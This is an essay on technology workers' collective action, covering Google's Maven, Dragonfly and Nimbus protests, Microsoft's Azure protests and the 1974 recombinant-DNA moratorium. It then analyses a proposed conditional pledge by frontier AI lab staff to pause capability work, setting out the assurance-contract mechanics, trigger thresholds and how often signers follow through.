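The technology industry's closest precedent for a delay pledge is the Never Again pledge of December 2016. Donald Trump had said during his campaign that he would create a database to track Muslims in the United States, and 2,843 technology workers responded by pledging not to build databases that would target people by religion or national origin. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) counts the pledge as a success. Twitter was the only large company that had publicly opposed a registry before the pledge, and Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others did so afterwards. Each company's statement made the next one easier, just as each person who joins a riot in Granovetter's model makes it easier for the next to join.

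The administration never pursued the registry, so no signer had to refuse any work. The companies gave up very little, since nobody had offered them a contract to build one. The pledge shows that thousands of technology workers will publicly promise to refuse certain work, but it doesn't show how many would keep that promise if they had to give something up.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's contract was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a military cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. When employees learned of Maven in 2018, they wrote a letter, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors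 would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the contract would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent, which was a threat of sorts because the signatories were part of that talent.

About 4,000 people signed the letter, close to 5 percent of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In April, executives debated some of the employees who wrote it in front of their colleagues, but this did not calm the staff. Around a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

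Nine engineers in Google's cloud division then refused to build an "air gap", which would physically separate machines holding government data from all others. Google needed it to compete for secure government contracts. According to Boag and colleagues, the feature was not technically difficult and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. But the nine were influential, and the company did not want to alienate or bypass them. Their leverage seems to have come more from their standing among colleagues than from any skill only they had.

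On June 1, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would still finish the work, which ran until March 2019, and had not promised to stay out of other military AI projects. A week later, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The protesters had won most of their first demand and part of the second.

Google did not revive the Maven contract, but it dropped its promise about weapons after less than seven years. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares the Maven protest with the one against Google's 2026 Pentagon deal. By early May, about 1,000 employees had signed the letter against that deal, a quarter as many as in 2018, even though the company had roughly doubled in size. Management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

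Part of the explanation is that organising had become harder. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. She added that layoffs had weakened employees' position throughout the industry. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

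Google also had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon than it did in 2018, when it gave up $9 million and the prospect of more. By 2026 most of its rivals, including Microsoft and Amazon, had accepted similar terms. Anthropic, the exception, was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk" and tell defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could point to both facts, and the prospect of similar treatment would worry any executive, whatever their staff thought.

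### Dragonfly and the walkout

Two months after the Maven announcement, The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about the ethics of such projects. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called the "forfeiture of our values". *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) cites his resignation as an example of one person acting alone.

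Members of Google's privacy team also objected, after discovering that the Dragonfly engineers were using search data the team had not reviewed. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that losing access to this data had effectively stopped the project, and a Google executive told a Senate committee the following July that the company had terminated it. The cancellation has lasted longer than the weapons pledge, but it cannot be credited to the staff protest alone, because politicians and human rights groups had also attacked Dragonfly.

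The largest protest in Google's history was over the treatment of its own staff. On November 1, 2018, more than 20,000 employees walked out after The New York Times reported that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual misconduct. Boag and colleagues put the turnout at over a quarter of the workforce, though Alphabet's headcount of about 94,000 at the time suggests it was closer to a fifth. The protesters' demands included more openness about harassment cases and an employee representative on the board. Google published an internal report on such cases, and in February 2019 it stopped forcing employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court, but it did not give employees a board seat.

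Taking part carried little risk. So many people joined that Google could hardly have punished them all, they were away from their desks for a few hours at most, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff in advance that the company would support them. But in April 2019 two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said that managers had tried to demote them or change their jobs. Google denied retaliating, and both women left that summer. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) treat the two as victims of retaliation and observe that individuals often bear the risk of organising a collective action.

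Conditional pledges have this problem too. A high threshold protects the people who sign, because they act only once many others have signed, but it doesn't protect whoever has to approach colleagues when there are only a few signatures.

### From letters to a union

In January 2021 hundreds of Google employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union. According to Accountable Tech, it represented only a fraction of Google's 260,000 employees and contractors, and its organisers wanted to start building an organisation before they had a majority. Google has no duty to bargain with a union of this kind, but members gained an organisation that would continue after any one protest ended.

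Technology workers formed twelve unions in 2021, more than in any earlier year, mostly at smaller companies where it was easier to organise, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022). Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that when employees of a technology company protested over social issues, they became more likely to organise over pay and conditions at the same company six months to a year later. The researchers attribute this to protest creating solidarity among those who take part and bringing them into conflict with management. Alternatively, distrust of management may cause both the protests and the later organising. Either explanation fits the staff of Google DeepMind in London, who moved to a union drive after their petitions were ignored.

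If the researchers are right, a failed petition may still be useful because its signers have found one another. An anonymous petition or poll would not have this benefit unless it gave participants a way to meet.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies published a letter asking their employers to cancel it, because they feared Israel would use the technology against Palestinians. The letter was anonymous (*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, 2025), and the signers explained that they feared retaliation.

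In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, including in the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google continued the contract and dismissed 28 people within days, then more the following week. The organisers put the total at about 50 and said that some of those dismissed had not taken part.

Abdalla argues that companies have adapted to activism by retaliating more and by signing contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from staff. The Nimbus contract reportedly contains such terms. These terms are very useful to managers facing a petition, because they can say that the contract prevents them from cancelling.

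The protests at Microsoft were similar but partly succeeded. In April 2025 an employee interrupted a speech by the head of Microsoft's AI division at the company's fiftieth anniversary celebration to protest against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed that employee and another protester. In August The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate.

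Later that month, employees and outside activists set up a camp at the company's headquarters and invited executives to negotiate (TRT World, *Microsoft workers stage protest at headquarters over Israel military contracts*). They called on colleagues to strike until Microsoft ended all its contracts with the Israeli government and military. Seven people then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and police arrested them. Only two were current employees. Microsoft fired both, along with two others who had joined the protests at headquarters, citing safety concerns and serious breaches of policy (TRT World, *Microsoft fires two more employees over pro-Palestine protests*).

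In September 2025, after the review, Microsoft cut off some services to one Israeli military intelligence unit. Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email* reports that a technician who resigned in June 2026 credited the camp with helping to cause this. Press coverage seems to have mattered more, because Microsoft had ordered the review before the camp went up. But The Guardian's investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents, so employees may have achieved more by passing on information than by occupying an office.

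The campaign has won nothing comparable since. In June 2026, protesters disrupted Microsoft's Build conference for the third year running, according to *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (The Arab Daily News, 2026), which appears to reprint the campaign's own statement. In August, organisers were still asking the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

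Whether protesting workers are dismissed depends at least as much on how many take part as on whether they disrupt work or sign a petition. Abdalla points out that a company can easily replace two protesting workers but would struggle to replace 2,000. The sit-ins at Google and Microsoft involved dozens of people at most, and the participants had broken rules, which gave their employers a reason to dismiss them.

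### Are the famous cases typical?

Most protests by technology workers never become famous. In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, Anonymous and Chau counted how often users of Hacker News, a forum popular with software engineers, commented on 477 actions. Ten actions drew 47 percent of the comments. All ten took place in the United States, and nine involved mainly white-collar workers. Comments on one forum are a crude measure of fame, but anyone who judges what works from the protests they remember is probably relying on a similarly skewed sample.

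The 477 actions come from a public archive run by Collective Action in Tech, a project that also campaigns for workers to organise. Boag and colleagues sorted 150 of its entries on ethical issues by type. Nearly half, 73, were letters or petitions, and 11 were protest strikes. The archive held no strike by a majority of a company's workers. A delay pledge that took effect across the frontier labs would therefore have no precedent in this record.

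AI was a minor subject of protest until recently. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that only 25 of more than 300 actions between 2010 and 2020 involved it, and 10 of those were against specific corporate contracts. Some were protests by food couriers or online pieceworkers about how algorithms managed them.

In a separate search of American newspapers, Abdalla found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft employees, including actions by individuals. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22 percent, and lawsuits made up 16 percent. The most common cause was working conditions, at 28 percent. Pro-Palestinian and anti-war protests together accounted for 14 percent.

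Both collections depend on what newspapers chose to cover, and only about 40 percent of the actions overlapped when Abdalla compared them, so both must be missing a great deal. Neither gives a success rate, which is a bigger limitation for anyone planning a pledge. Boag and colleagues say the archive makes it hard to tell whether an action worked, because it records single events rather than whole campaigns. A company that quietly dropped a project after a few engineers complained would probably not appear in either collection.

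The belief that protest works less well than it used to therefore rests on how people who know the field well interpret the prominent cases. Boag and colleagues write that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1 to 3 percent of a workforce could sometimes win by creating bad publicity, and that companies then learned to wait for it to pass. An estimated 3.3 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which would have been a respectable share by that standard. Abdalla also thinks successes have become rarer. Reported actions at Google and Microsoft also peaked in the late 2010s, but this may only be because newspapers lost interest.

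Abdalla asked current and former employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests to rank 37 tactics by risk and by impact. They tended to rank riskier tactics as having more impact, and among forms of protest they put strikes and disruptive workplace protests highest on both. They thought quitting loudly was only slightly riskier than quitting quietly and much more effective. These are the opinions of a few committed activists, only five of whom completed the whole ranking. A risky protest can also achieve nothing, as happened with Nimbus.

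### Biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. These were experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or splice DNA from animal viruses into DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

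In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the following year and required the researchers it funded to follow them. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. The rules that replaced it became looser over the years as the feared accidents did not happen.

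Several things made this possible. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders largely knew one another. Most depended on public money, so the funder could enforce whatever the scientists agreed. Hardly any companies stood to lose out, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg doubted that the approach would work again in a field where many scientists worked for companies. He recalled that those at Asilomar had mostly worked in public institutions and could speak freely.

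An early sign that he was right came in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to clone the gene for insulin. The team used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. It later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. The breach was minor and probably harmless, but it came within a year of the guidelines, in the part of the field with the most money at stake.

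The second, more recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed it was safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of the 38 had been interested in building mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks.

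This recommendation has wide support among scientists, but it is not binding and has not yet faced much pressure. The scientists who made it thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Nobody was selling them, and most of the hoped-for benefits, such as longer-lasting drugs, need only mirror-image molecules, which the scientists wanted researchers to keep studying. Adamala gave up a line of research without having to give up her career.

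AI labs partly meet one of these conditions. Few companies are at the frontier, and many of their researchers have worked together. But the labs run on private investment and sales, so no funder is in the NIH's position, and a government would have to pass a law or find some other way to enforce restraint. The labs are also in a commercial race far larger than the contest over insulin.

The biologists had another advantage: Berg and his co-signers mostly ran their own laboratories, so they could postpone an experiment without anyone's permission. A researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind who makes the same promise is offering to withhold her labour from a project that somebody else controls. An agreement among the heads of the labs would be a closer equivalent of the 1974 letter.

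### What went with success

The table compares the technology campaigns. All of them had a good deal of press coverage.

| Campaign | Main demand | Work withheld | Management's attitude | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | End one small contract and ban weapons work | Nine engineers refused a task; about a dozen people resigned | Nervous about publicity | Google let the contract lapse; weapons pledge gone since 2025 |
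| Dragonfly, 2018 | Openness about one project | A few resignations | Privacy team objected | Google terminated the project |
| Walkout, 2018 | Change how Google handled harassment | About a fifth of staff, for a few hours | Chief executive supportive | Google ended forced arbitration; no board seat |
| Nimbus, 2024 | End one large contract | Sit-ins by a small group | No visible split | About 50 dismissals; contract continues |
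| Microsoft, 2025 | End all contracts with the Israeli government and military | Protests by a small group | No visible split | Some services to one unit ended |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Reject classified military use | None on a visible scale | No visible split | Deal stands |

The campaigns that won and those that lost all had press attention, so it cannot explain the difference between them. It may still be necessary, because companies can ignore a complaint that nobody outside hears about. Both the Dragonfly protest and Microsoft's review of its Israeli contracts began with a news report.

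A single identifiable project helps because everyone can see whether the company has stopped it. Four thousand signatures were enough to end Maven, a $9 million contract that Google could let lapse while carrying on with everything else. Nimbus was just as identifiable but worth far more, and the protests against it failed. Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey that fits these cases well: "High concession costs require high power". Slowing the development of frontier models would cost a lab far more than any concession in the table. It is also a much vaguer demand, though staff could make it more specific by naming a particular model or training run.

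Workers with scarce skills have power when they refuse to use them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* cites researcher Haydn Belfield's argument that activism in AI has benefited from a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. McAlevey gives the example of a pork factory, where the workers who unloaded the hogs could stop the whole production line by themselves. Boag and colleagues expect to see similar groups in technology companies. They name the nine engineers at Google as the closest case so far, though an imperfect one because other people could have done the work. The staff who run the largest training runs at a frontier lab may be a better example, at least until AI can do more of their job.

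There is least evidence on divided management, because outsiders seldom see executives disagree. In emails leaked during the Maven dispute, a senior AI scientist at Google warned colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when announcing the contract, which suggests unease more than opposition. Management was split over Dragonfly, and the privacy team could obstruct the project in a way that petitioners could not. The Nimbus protesters faced managers who openly wanted the contract. Staff who want slower AI development are better placed in this respect, since several of their chief executives have said publicly that they want it too.

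## How would a conditional pledge to delay work operate?

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking people to promise that they will stop work once enough others have promised the same, which none of those campaigns did. It appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. The moratorium on mirror bacteria partly inspired its author, who could not lead the project and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to build it.

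### The proposal, step by step

The organisers would first survey lab employees, asking whether there is any version of the pledge they would publicly sign and, if not, what deters them. The answers would help settle how many people must sign at each lab (N) and how many months they would stop work (K). If many people would stop for two months but hardly anyone for six, the organisers would know to ask for two. Because the survey asks about intentions that could get someone fired, the author thinks it would probably need approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that oversees research on people in the US. The organisers would therefore need to partner with a university or research institute.

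If the survey finds acceptable terms, the organisers build a secure website. Each signer gives her real name, proves that she works at one of the seven listed labs and makes the pledge. The site holds the names in escrow, keeping them confidential until a set condition is met. Until then, it publishes the number of signers at each lab under a code name, such as "Org. A: 27". Once every lab has at least N signers, the site publishes the names and the signers are supposed to stop.

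The author wants public tallies both to signal to outsiders and to warn signers when the trigger is close, so they can plan. A signer could revoke her pledge if her circumstances changed, and should revoke it if she left the lab.

The code names would not hide much, because anyone who had seen the figures for Pacing the Frontier would guess that the lab with the most signers was Anthropic. The author also admits to having no real way to check where people work without alerting their employers.

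As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have launched such a pledge. Scott Alexander is in touch with people who are organising lab staff, and his November essay, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, mentions staff groups and legal advice but no pledge. A pledge circulated only by private invitation could exist without outsiders knowing about it.

### Assurance contracts

The proposal is a form of assurance contract, in which everyone contributes, but only if a threshold is met. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to keep out a flood. Each resident gains 900 if everyone helps build it, gains 950 if the others build it without him, and loses 100 if he works on it alone.

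The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up, because then people lose nothing by turning up if too few others do. But a turnout of 950 is still better than 900, so residents may free ride. The mayor can remove that temptation by requiring everyone to turn up before work starts, but then the town floods if even one person refuses.

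The LessWrong proposal combines the mayor's two schemes. Within a lab it resembles the first, since more than N people may be willing to sign and any one of them can leave signing to the others. Between labs it resembles the second, since every lab has to reach N. The staff of one lab therefore can't free ride on the staff of another, but the staff of any one lab can block the whole pledge.

Tabarrok points out that an assurance contract can also fail simply because people expect it to. Suppose that agreeing to contribute takes a little effort, such as walking to the town hall. Anyone who expects the others to refuse will then refuse too, so the pessimism is self-fulfilling. A lab employee has a stronger reason to refuse, because her name could leak if she signs.

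His remedy is the dominant assurance contract, under which the organiser pays everyone who signed a bonus if the contract fails. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* gives the example of a village that wants a road requiring every villager to contribute. After costs, a villager who signs makes $1 if somebody else refuses and $5 if everybody signs, while one who refuses makes nothing. Signing is better whatever the others do, so expecting others to refuse is no longer a reason to refuse.

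The contract is less reliable when people value the road differently and the organiser can't tell who values it most. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are spread evenly and the road costs nothing to build. A profit-seeking organiser would set the threshold at about half the group, and the contract would succeed only half the time.

A forum commenter suggested a version for AI labs in which engineers would agree to quit together if at least 90 percent of the engineers at certain labs signed. If too few signed, each signer would get $500. If the pledge failed with as many signers as Pacing the Frontier had at launch, these payments would cost a donor $567,000, which is not prohibitive.

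However, the bonus only works if the organiser can collect what signers owe when the contract succeeds. An organiser can collect $9 from a villager but can't force a researcher to stop working. Someone with no intention of stopping could sign, take the $500 if the pledge failed and keep working if it succeeded. The bonus would attract such people, so the number of signers would be a poor measure of how many were willing to stop.

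It also compensates people when the pledge fails, but a researcher loses little then if her name stays secret. She loses money when the pledge succeeds. A strike fund, from which unions pay members during a stoppage, would cover part of the loss. In a LessWrong discussion, *What if AI safety employees unionised*, one participant noted that some union contracts also let employees go on earning their shares during a strike. A strike fund would need $15 million to replace three months of pay for 200 people earning $300,000 a year each.

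### Holding names instead of money

Cashman's *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) works out the theory of a closely related arrangement, the "Social Assurance Contract". People sign a controversial statement in private, and an administrator publishes the statement with all their names once enough have signed. If too few sign, nobody learns who they were. A cryptographic system could replace the administrator, so that nobody has to trust a single party.

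Cashman compares this contract with asking people to sign openly. The contract helps when the exposure it prevents outweighs the burden of signing. That burden matters more when publication is unlikely, because signers bear it even if the contract fails. In his worked example, the contract slightly lowers the point at which people start to join, from 0.643 with open signing to 0.618 on an index of how favourable conditions are for a public coalition.

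His model also assumes a vanguard, a group that would speak out under either arrangement. A contract can enlarge this group, but his results depend on the group already existing and on signers believing they can reach the threshold. Anthropic has a vanguard, since some of its staff have already stated their fears under their own names. One is much harder to identify at xAI or DeepSeek.

Once the statement is public, Cashman's signers have done everything they agreed to do, but the signers of a delay pledge still have to stop work, and by then their managers know who they are.

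### Finding the largest group willing to act

An organiser who has to choose N, the number of signatories that triggers the pledge, in advance can easily choose badly. In the altered version of Granovetter's crowd, only one person acts. A trigger of three would get the others to act too, but the organiser would have to know to choose three.

A platform could instead ask each person privately how many others would have to join her before she would act, and then find the largest group whose members would all be satisfied. Its size is the largest n for which at least n people each need no more than n − 1 others. In the altered crowd, n is 100, because each person would act with 99 others and nobody needs more than that.

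The calculation is easy to do by hand. It starts by assuming that everyone joins, then removes anyone whose requirement is not met, and repeats this until nobody else drops out. Suppose seven employees need 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 9 and 20 others to join. If all seven join, each has six others, so the two who need 9 and 20 drop out. Each of the remaining five has four others, which is enough for all of them.

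A fixed trigger would work for these seven people only if it were exactly five signatures. With a trigger of six, the pledge would fall one signature short. A trigger of four would also fail, because it guarantees each signer only three others, and only two of the seven would sign on that guarantee.

In the earlier formula, F(r) = r at both one rioter and 100 rioters. The crowd starts with nobody rioting and stops at the lowest such point, while the platform starts with everybody included and stops at the highest. The method also works across labs. An employee could require 50 colleagues and 30 people at each rival lab to join, and the platform would cross people out in the same way.

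The calculation assumes that nobody becomes less willing to take part as the group grows. Cashman cites evidence from protests in Hong Kong that expecting others to turn out can make people stay at home. The calculation also relies on honest answers. An employee who would act with 50 others but asks for 500 to be safe can keep the group from forming. The platform would also have to store a list of who would stop work under which conditions, which an employer would want to see even more than a list of signatures.

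### Testing the trigger on real numbers

The launch-day signatures on Pacing the Frontier give some idea of how the proposed trigger would fare. By akrolsmir's count, they ran from 533 at Anthropic down to 62 at Meta, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all meet an N of 50. The pledge would still fail if xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek each had to reach that number too.

Four of the seven labs account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signers, which leaves 18 at all other employers. At least ten of those 18 worked for companies outside the seven, such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The other three labs therefore had at most eight signers between them, so even a trigger of three signers at each lab would have failed.

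These figures probably overstate support for the pledge, because signing the letter did not commit anyone to stopping work. If one in ten of the letter's signers also took the pledge, about 53 people would do so at Anthropic, 33 at OpenAI, 19 at Google and 6 at Meta, so only Anthropic would reach 50. Staff at the Chinese labs had little reason to sign a request to the US government, so the comparison is less fair to those labs.

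A low N, however, offers little protection. Fifty people are about half a percent of OpenAI's staff, and Google dismissed roughly that many over the Nimbus protests.

| Trigger | Would the letter's signers have met it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people at each of the seven labs | No | Staff at any one lab can block it |
| 50 people at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Yes, with 12 to spare at Meta | The other labs carry on |
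| 1,000 people in total | Yes | Nearly half are at one company |
| 5 percent of staff at each lab | Only at Anthropic | Headcounts are unreliable |
| Most of a named team | Unknown | Managers can guess who signed |

A threshold set as a share of staff is fairer than a fixed number when labs differ in size. By the headcounts Mowshowitz reproduced, 5 percent of OpenAI would be about 520 people, and the letter had 350 signers there on the evening of its launch. But those headcounts are rough, so the signers and the company could easily disagree about whether the pledge had taken effect. A share of research staff would be more meaningful, but outsiders know even less about how many researchers a lab employs.

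A trigger based on key teams would best reflect how much a stoppage would delay work. If half of the people who run the largest training runs stopped, they might delay a model more than several hundred employees drawn from the whole company. The letter does not show whether such people would sign. At least five OpenAI signers gave job titles in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, but many others gave only "Member of Technical Staff" or no title. Signers on small teams would also be easier to identify. If a site reports that 15 people on a team of 20 have signed, their manager can infer that any given member probably did. The company could also move people between teams or rename the teams, which could lead to disputes about whether the condition still applied.

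The remaining option is to leave some labs out. The LessWrong author asks whether Western staff would still take part if the pledge didn't cover the Chinese companies. That probably depends on K. One commenter compared labs using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. In May, the leading model scored 160 and Meta's best scored 155, while the leaders were improving by 13.6 points a year, which put Meta four to five months behind. The commenter estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind overall, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part.

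By that estimate, the leading labs could stop for a month or two without being overtaken by the labs left out. A six-month stoppage would probably put those other labs ahead, which is the outcome many worried staff most want to avoid. The gap between labs changes from month to month, so an organiser would have to estimate it again before choosing K.

Alexander suggests that staff groups at two labs could both refuse to build one risky design. This would need far less participation, but it would also delay far less work. An organiser could start with this pledge and add labs later, lengthening the stoppage as each one joined, although every extra condition makes the pledge harder to explain to a busy colleague.

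### Do people keep such promises?

The evidence that threshold contracts attract contributors is fairly good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, ran experiments in which people could contribute to group projects and got their money back if a project missed its target. Offering early contributors a bonus if the project failed was very effective, and it worked as well as offering the bonus to everyone. In another abstract, Cason and colleagues report that such designs "nearly double the rate of campaign success at very low cost". Tabarrok also writes in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses "work!", though he is testing his own invention.

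The bonuses don't persuade everyone. In a question-and-answer session at Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok said that, in theory, people keep signing up for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold. An audience member then asked why some of Tabarrok's experimental subjects had not contributed.

None of this shows whether lab staff would keep a promise to stop work. People in these experiments decide only once, when they hand over money, as they do on crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, which charges backers automatically when a project reaches its target. Once a delay pledge takes effect, a researcher who signed it has to decide again every working day whether to keep it.

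The Free State Project is a closer comparison. It began in 2001 as a plan to concentrate American libertarians in one state to influence its politics. Signers promised to move within five years once 20,000 people had signed, and in 2003 they chose New Hampshire. The project reached 20,000 signers in February 2016. By 2022 it counted a little over 6,000 people who had moved, including nearly 2,000 who moved before the project reached that threshold. So a year after the deadline, at most about three in ten signers had moved, and the share may be lower because the count can include people who never signed.

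Lab staff might be more likely to keep their pledge than the libertarians were. Moving house for good is a bigger sacrifice than stopping work for a few months, and some of the libertarians had signed more than a decade before the trigger, by which time they had jobs and children elsewhere. But lab staff might be dismissed for keeping their pledge, a threat the libertarians didn't face.

If only three in ten signers followed through, an organiser who wanted 50 people to stop work at each company would need about 167 signatures at each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had more than that on Pacing the Frontier, but Meta did not. This is a rough calculation from a single case, but it suggests that N should be well above the number of people an organiser needs. Low follow-through is also a good reason to set an expiry date, which the LessWrong proposal does not include. If pledges lapsed after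 six months, organisers would not be relying on people who signed when their lives were very different.

Other conditional promises have hardly been tested. In 2005, more than 10,000 people in Britain used the website PledgeBank to promise that they would refuse to register for a national identity card if 10,000 others did the same. The government scrapped the cards in 2010, before most people would have had to register. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 but never had to carry out the threat. The biologists of 1974 did keep their promise, but they controlled their own laboratories.

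General platforms for conditional action have struggled to last. PledgeBank closed in 2015, according to *CollAction history and lessons learned*. CollAction, a later platform, asked people whether they would act "for good" if they knew a hundred or a million others would too.

Spartacus is the platform closest to what lab staff would need. Jordan Braunstein and a programmer known as Tetraspace built it with $34,000 in grants and launched it as a prototype in 2024. Spartacus.app's *an online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems* describes a site where people commit anonymously and everyone can see how many have joined. The site reveals participants' identities when a campaign reaches its goal. Campaigns can restrict who joins through identity checks or invitation codes, and Braunstein planned to let each participant set a personal threshold.

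Braunstein's sample campaign is set at an AI company. In it, an engineer called Jeremy thinks his employer's next release contains dangerous features, and he uses the site to find colleagues who agree. But he asks them only to join a group chat, where they can discuss what to do next. Braunstein agreed with a commenter that a first request should be small. He also concedes that the site cannot force people to follow through, and he expects some not to.

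Spartacus has since claimed successful pilots with unions and AI safety organisations, but no lab staff are known to have stopped work through it. It also plans to ask participants to stake money on their commitments. A signer of a delay pledge might deposit a month's salary and lose it if she kept working. The deposit would add the penalty the pledge lacks, but far fewer people would sign, and there would be a bank record of each one who did. Someone would also have to decide who had kept working.

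### What counts as capability work?

The person deciding would quickly have trouble defining which work the pledge covers. The LessWrong pledge covers "work on AI model advancement" but allows signers to keep working on AI safety projects, and at a lab the two overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also a better product. An engineer who keeps a computing cluster running helps everyone who uses it, including safety researchers. Research on how a model reasons may help a colleague train the next one more cheaply.

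If each signer interprets the pledge for herself, some will conclude that their existing work counts as safety work, and managers can encourage this by renaming projects. An outside committee could interpret the pledge instead, but it would need to know what each signer works on, which the company regards as confidential.

Narrower promises are easier to check. Signers could refuse to start or maintain any training run above a stated size, or to work on one named model. The nine engineers at Google who refused to build an air gap could easily tell whether they were keeping their word. But the company can move its effort to work that a narrow promise doesn't cover, so the organisers would need people with inside knowledge to draft it.

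### After the trigger

Even with clear terms, signers may back out. It is easy to let them withdraw while the total is far from the trigger, but dangerous when the total is close. Suppose 50 people sign at Meta, the site publishes their names, and ten change their minds that afternoon. The other 40 had agreed to act in a group of 50. Some will feel released from their promise, and each one who returns to work gives the next a better reason to do the same, as in Granovetter's cascade but in reverse.

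One remedy is a second round. When the count reaches N, the site could privately ask everyone to confirm within a few days, and publish the names only if enough still agree. People would then make their final decision knowing the stoppage was about to happen. But the delay would give someone time to tell a manager.

Staff who never signed could also undo much of the pledge's effect. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* considers a pause chosen by the company itself, during which capability researchers might secretly carry on inside the company or leave and speed up a rival. The post recommends keeping them happy with early warning, other projects, or even several years of paid leave. A company that wants the pause can afford this. The organisers of a staff pledge can't offer colleagues anything similar, and the company would presumably encourage those colleagues to take over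 the signers' work.

Some people, whom Cashman calls "infiltrators", may sign in bad faith. They could help push a contract over its threshold and then repudiate it as soon as the names came out, leaving the honest signers exposed in a smaller group than they had agreed to. A manager who wanted to identify the dissenters at his lab could do this with a few loyal employees. Cashman proposes requiring enough extra names to keep the group safe even if the largest plausible number of signers recant. Someone could also set up a fake contract to collect names and leak them. No threshold protects people against that, so they need some other reason to trust whoever runs the site.

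### When the tally stays low

The public tallies could make the pledge fail even if everyone acts in good faith. If a site shows 27 signers at a company of 10,000 after a month, an employee who would delay work only if 200 colleagues did too will see no point in signing. The tally then stays low for the next person who looks. Executives could cite the figure as proof that hardly anyone wants to stop, when people may simply not trust the website.

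The LessWrong author argues that even a failed pledge would have some value, because if researchers turn out to be unwilling to act, governments have less reason to let the industry regulate itself. But a legislator could just as well decide that the people who know the technology best aren't worried enough to give up a few months' pay.

Cashman's ideal version avoids this by hiding the names, the count and the attempt itself from outsiders if too few people sign. This would protect a delay pledge from a discouraging start, but it would also remove both of the author's reasons for publishing tallies.

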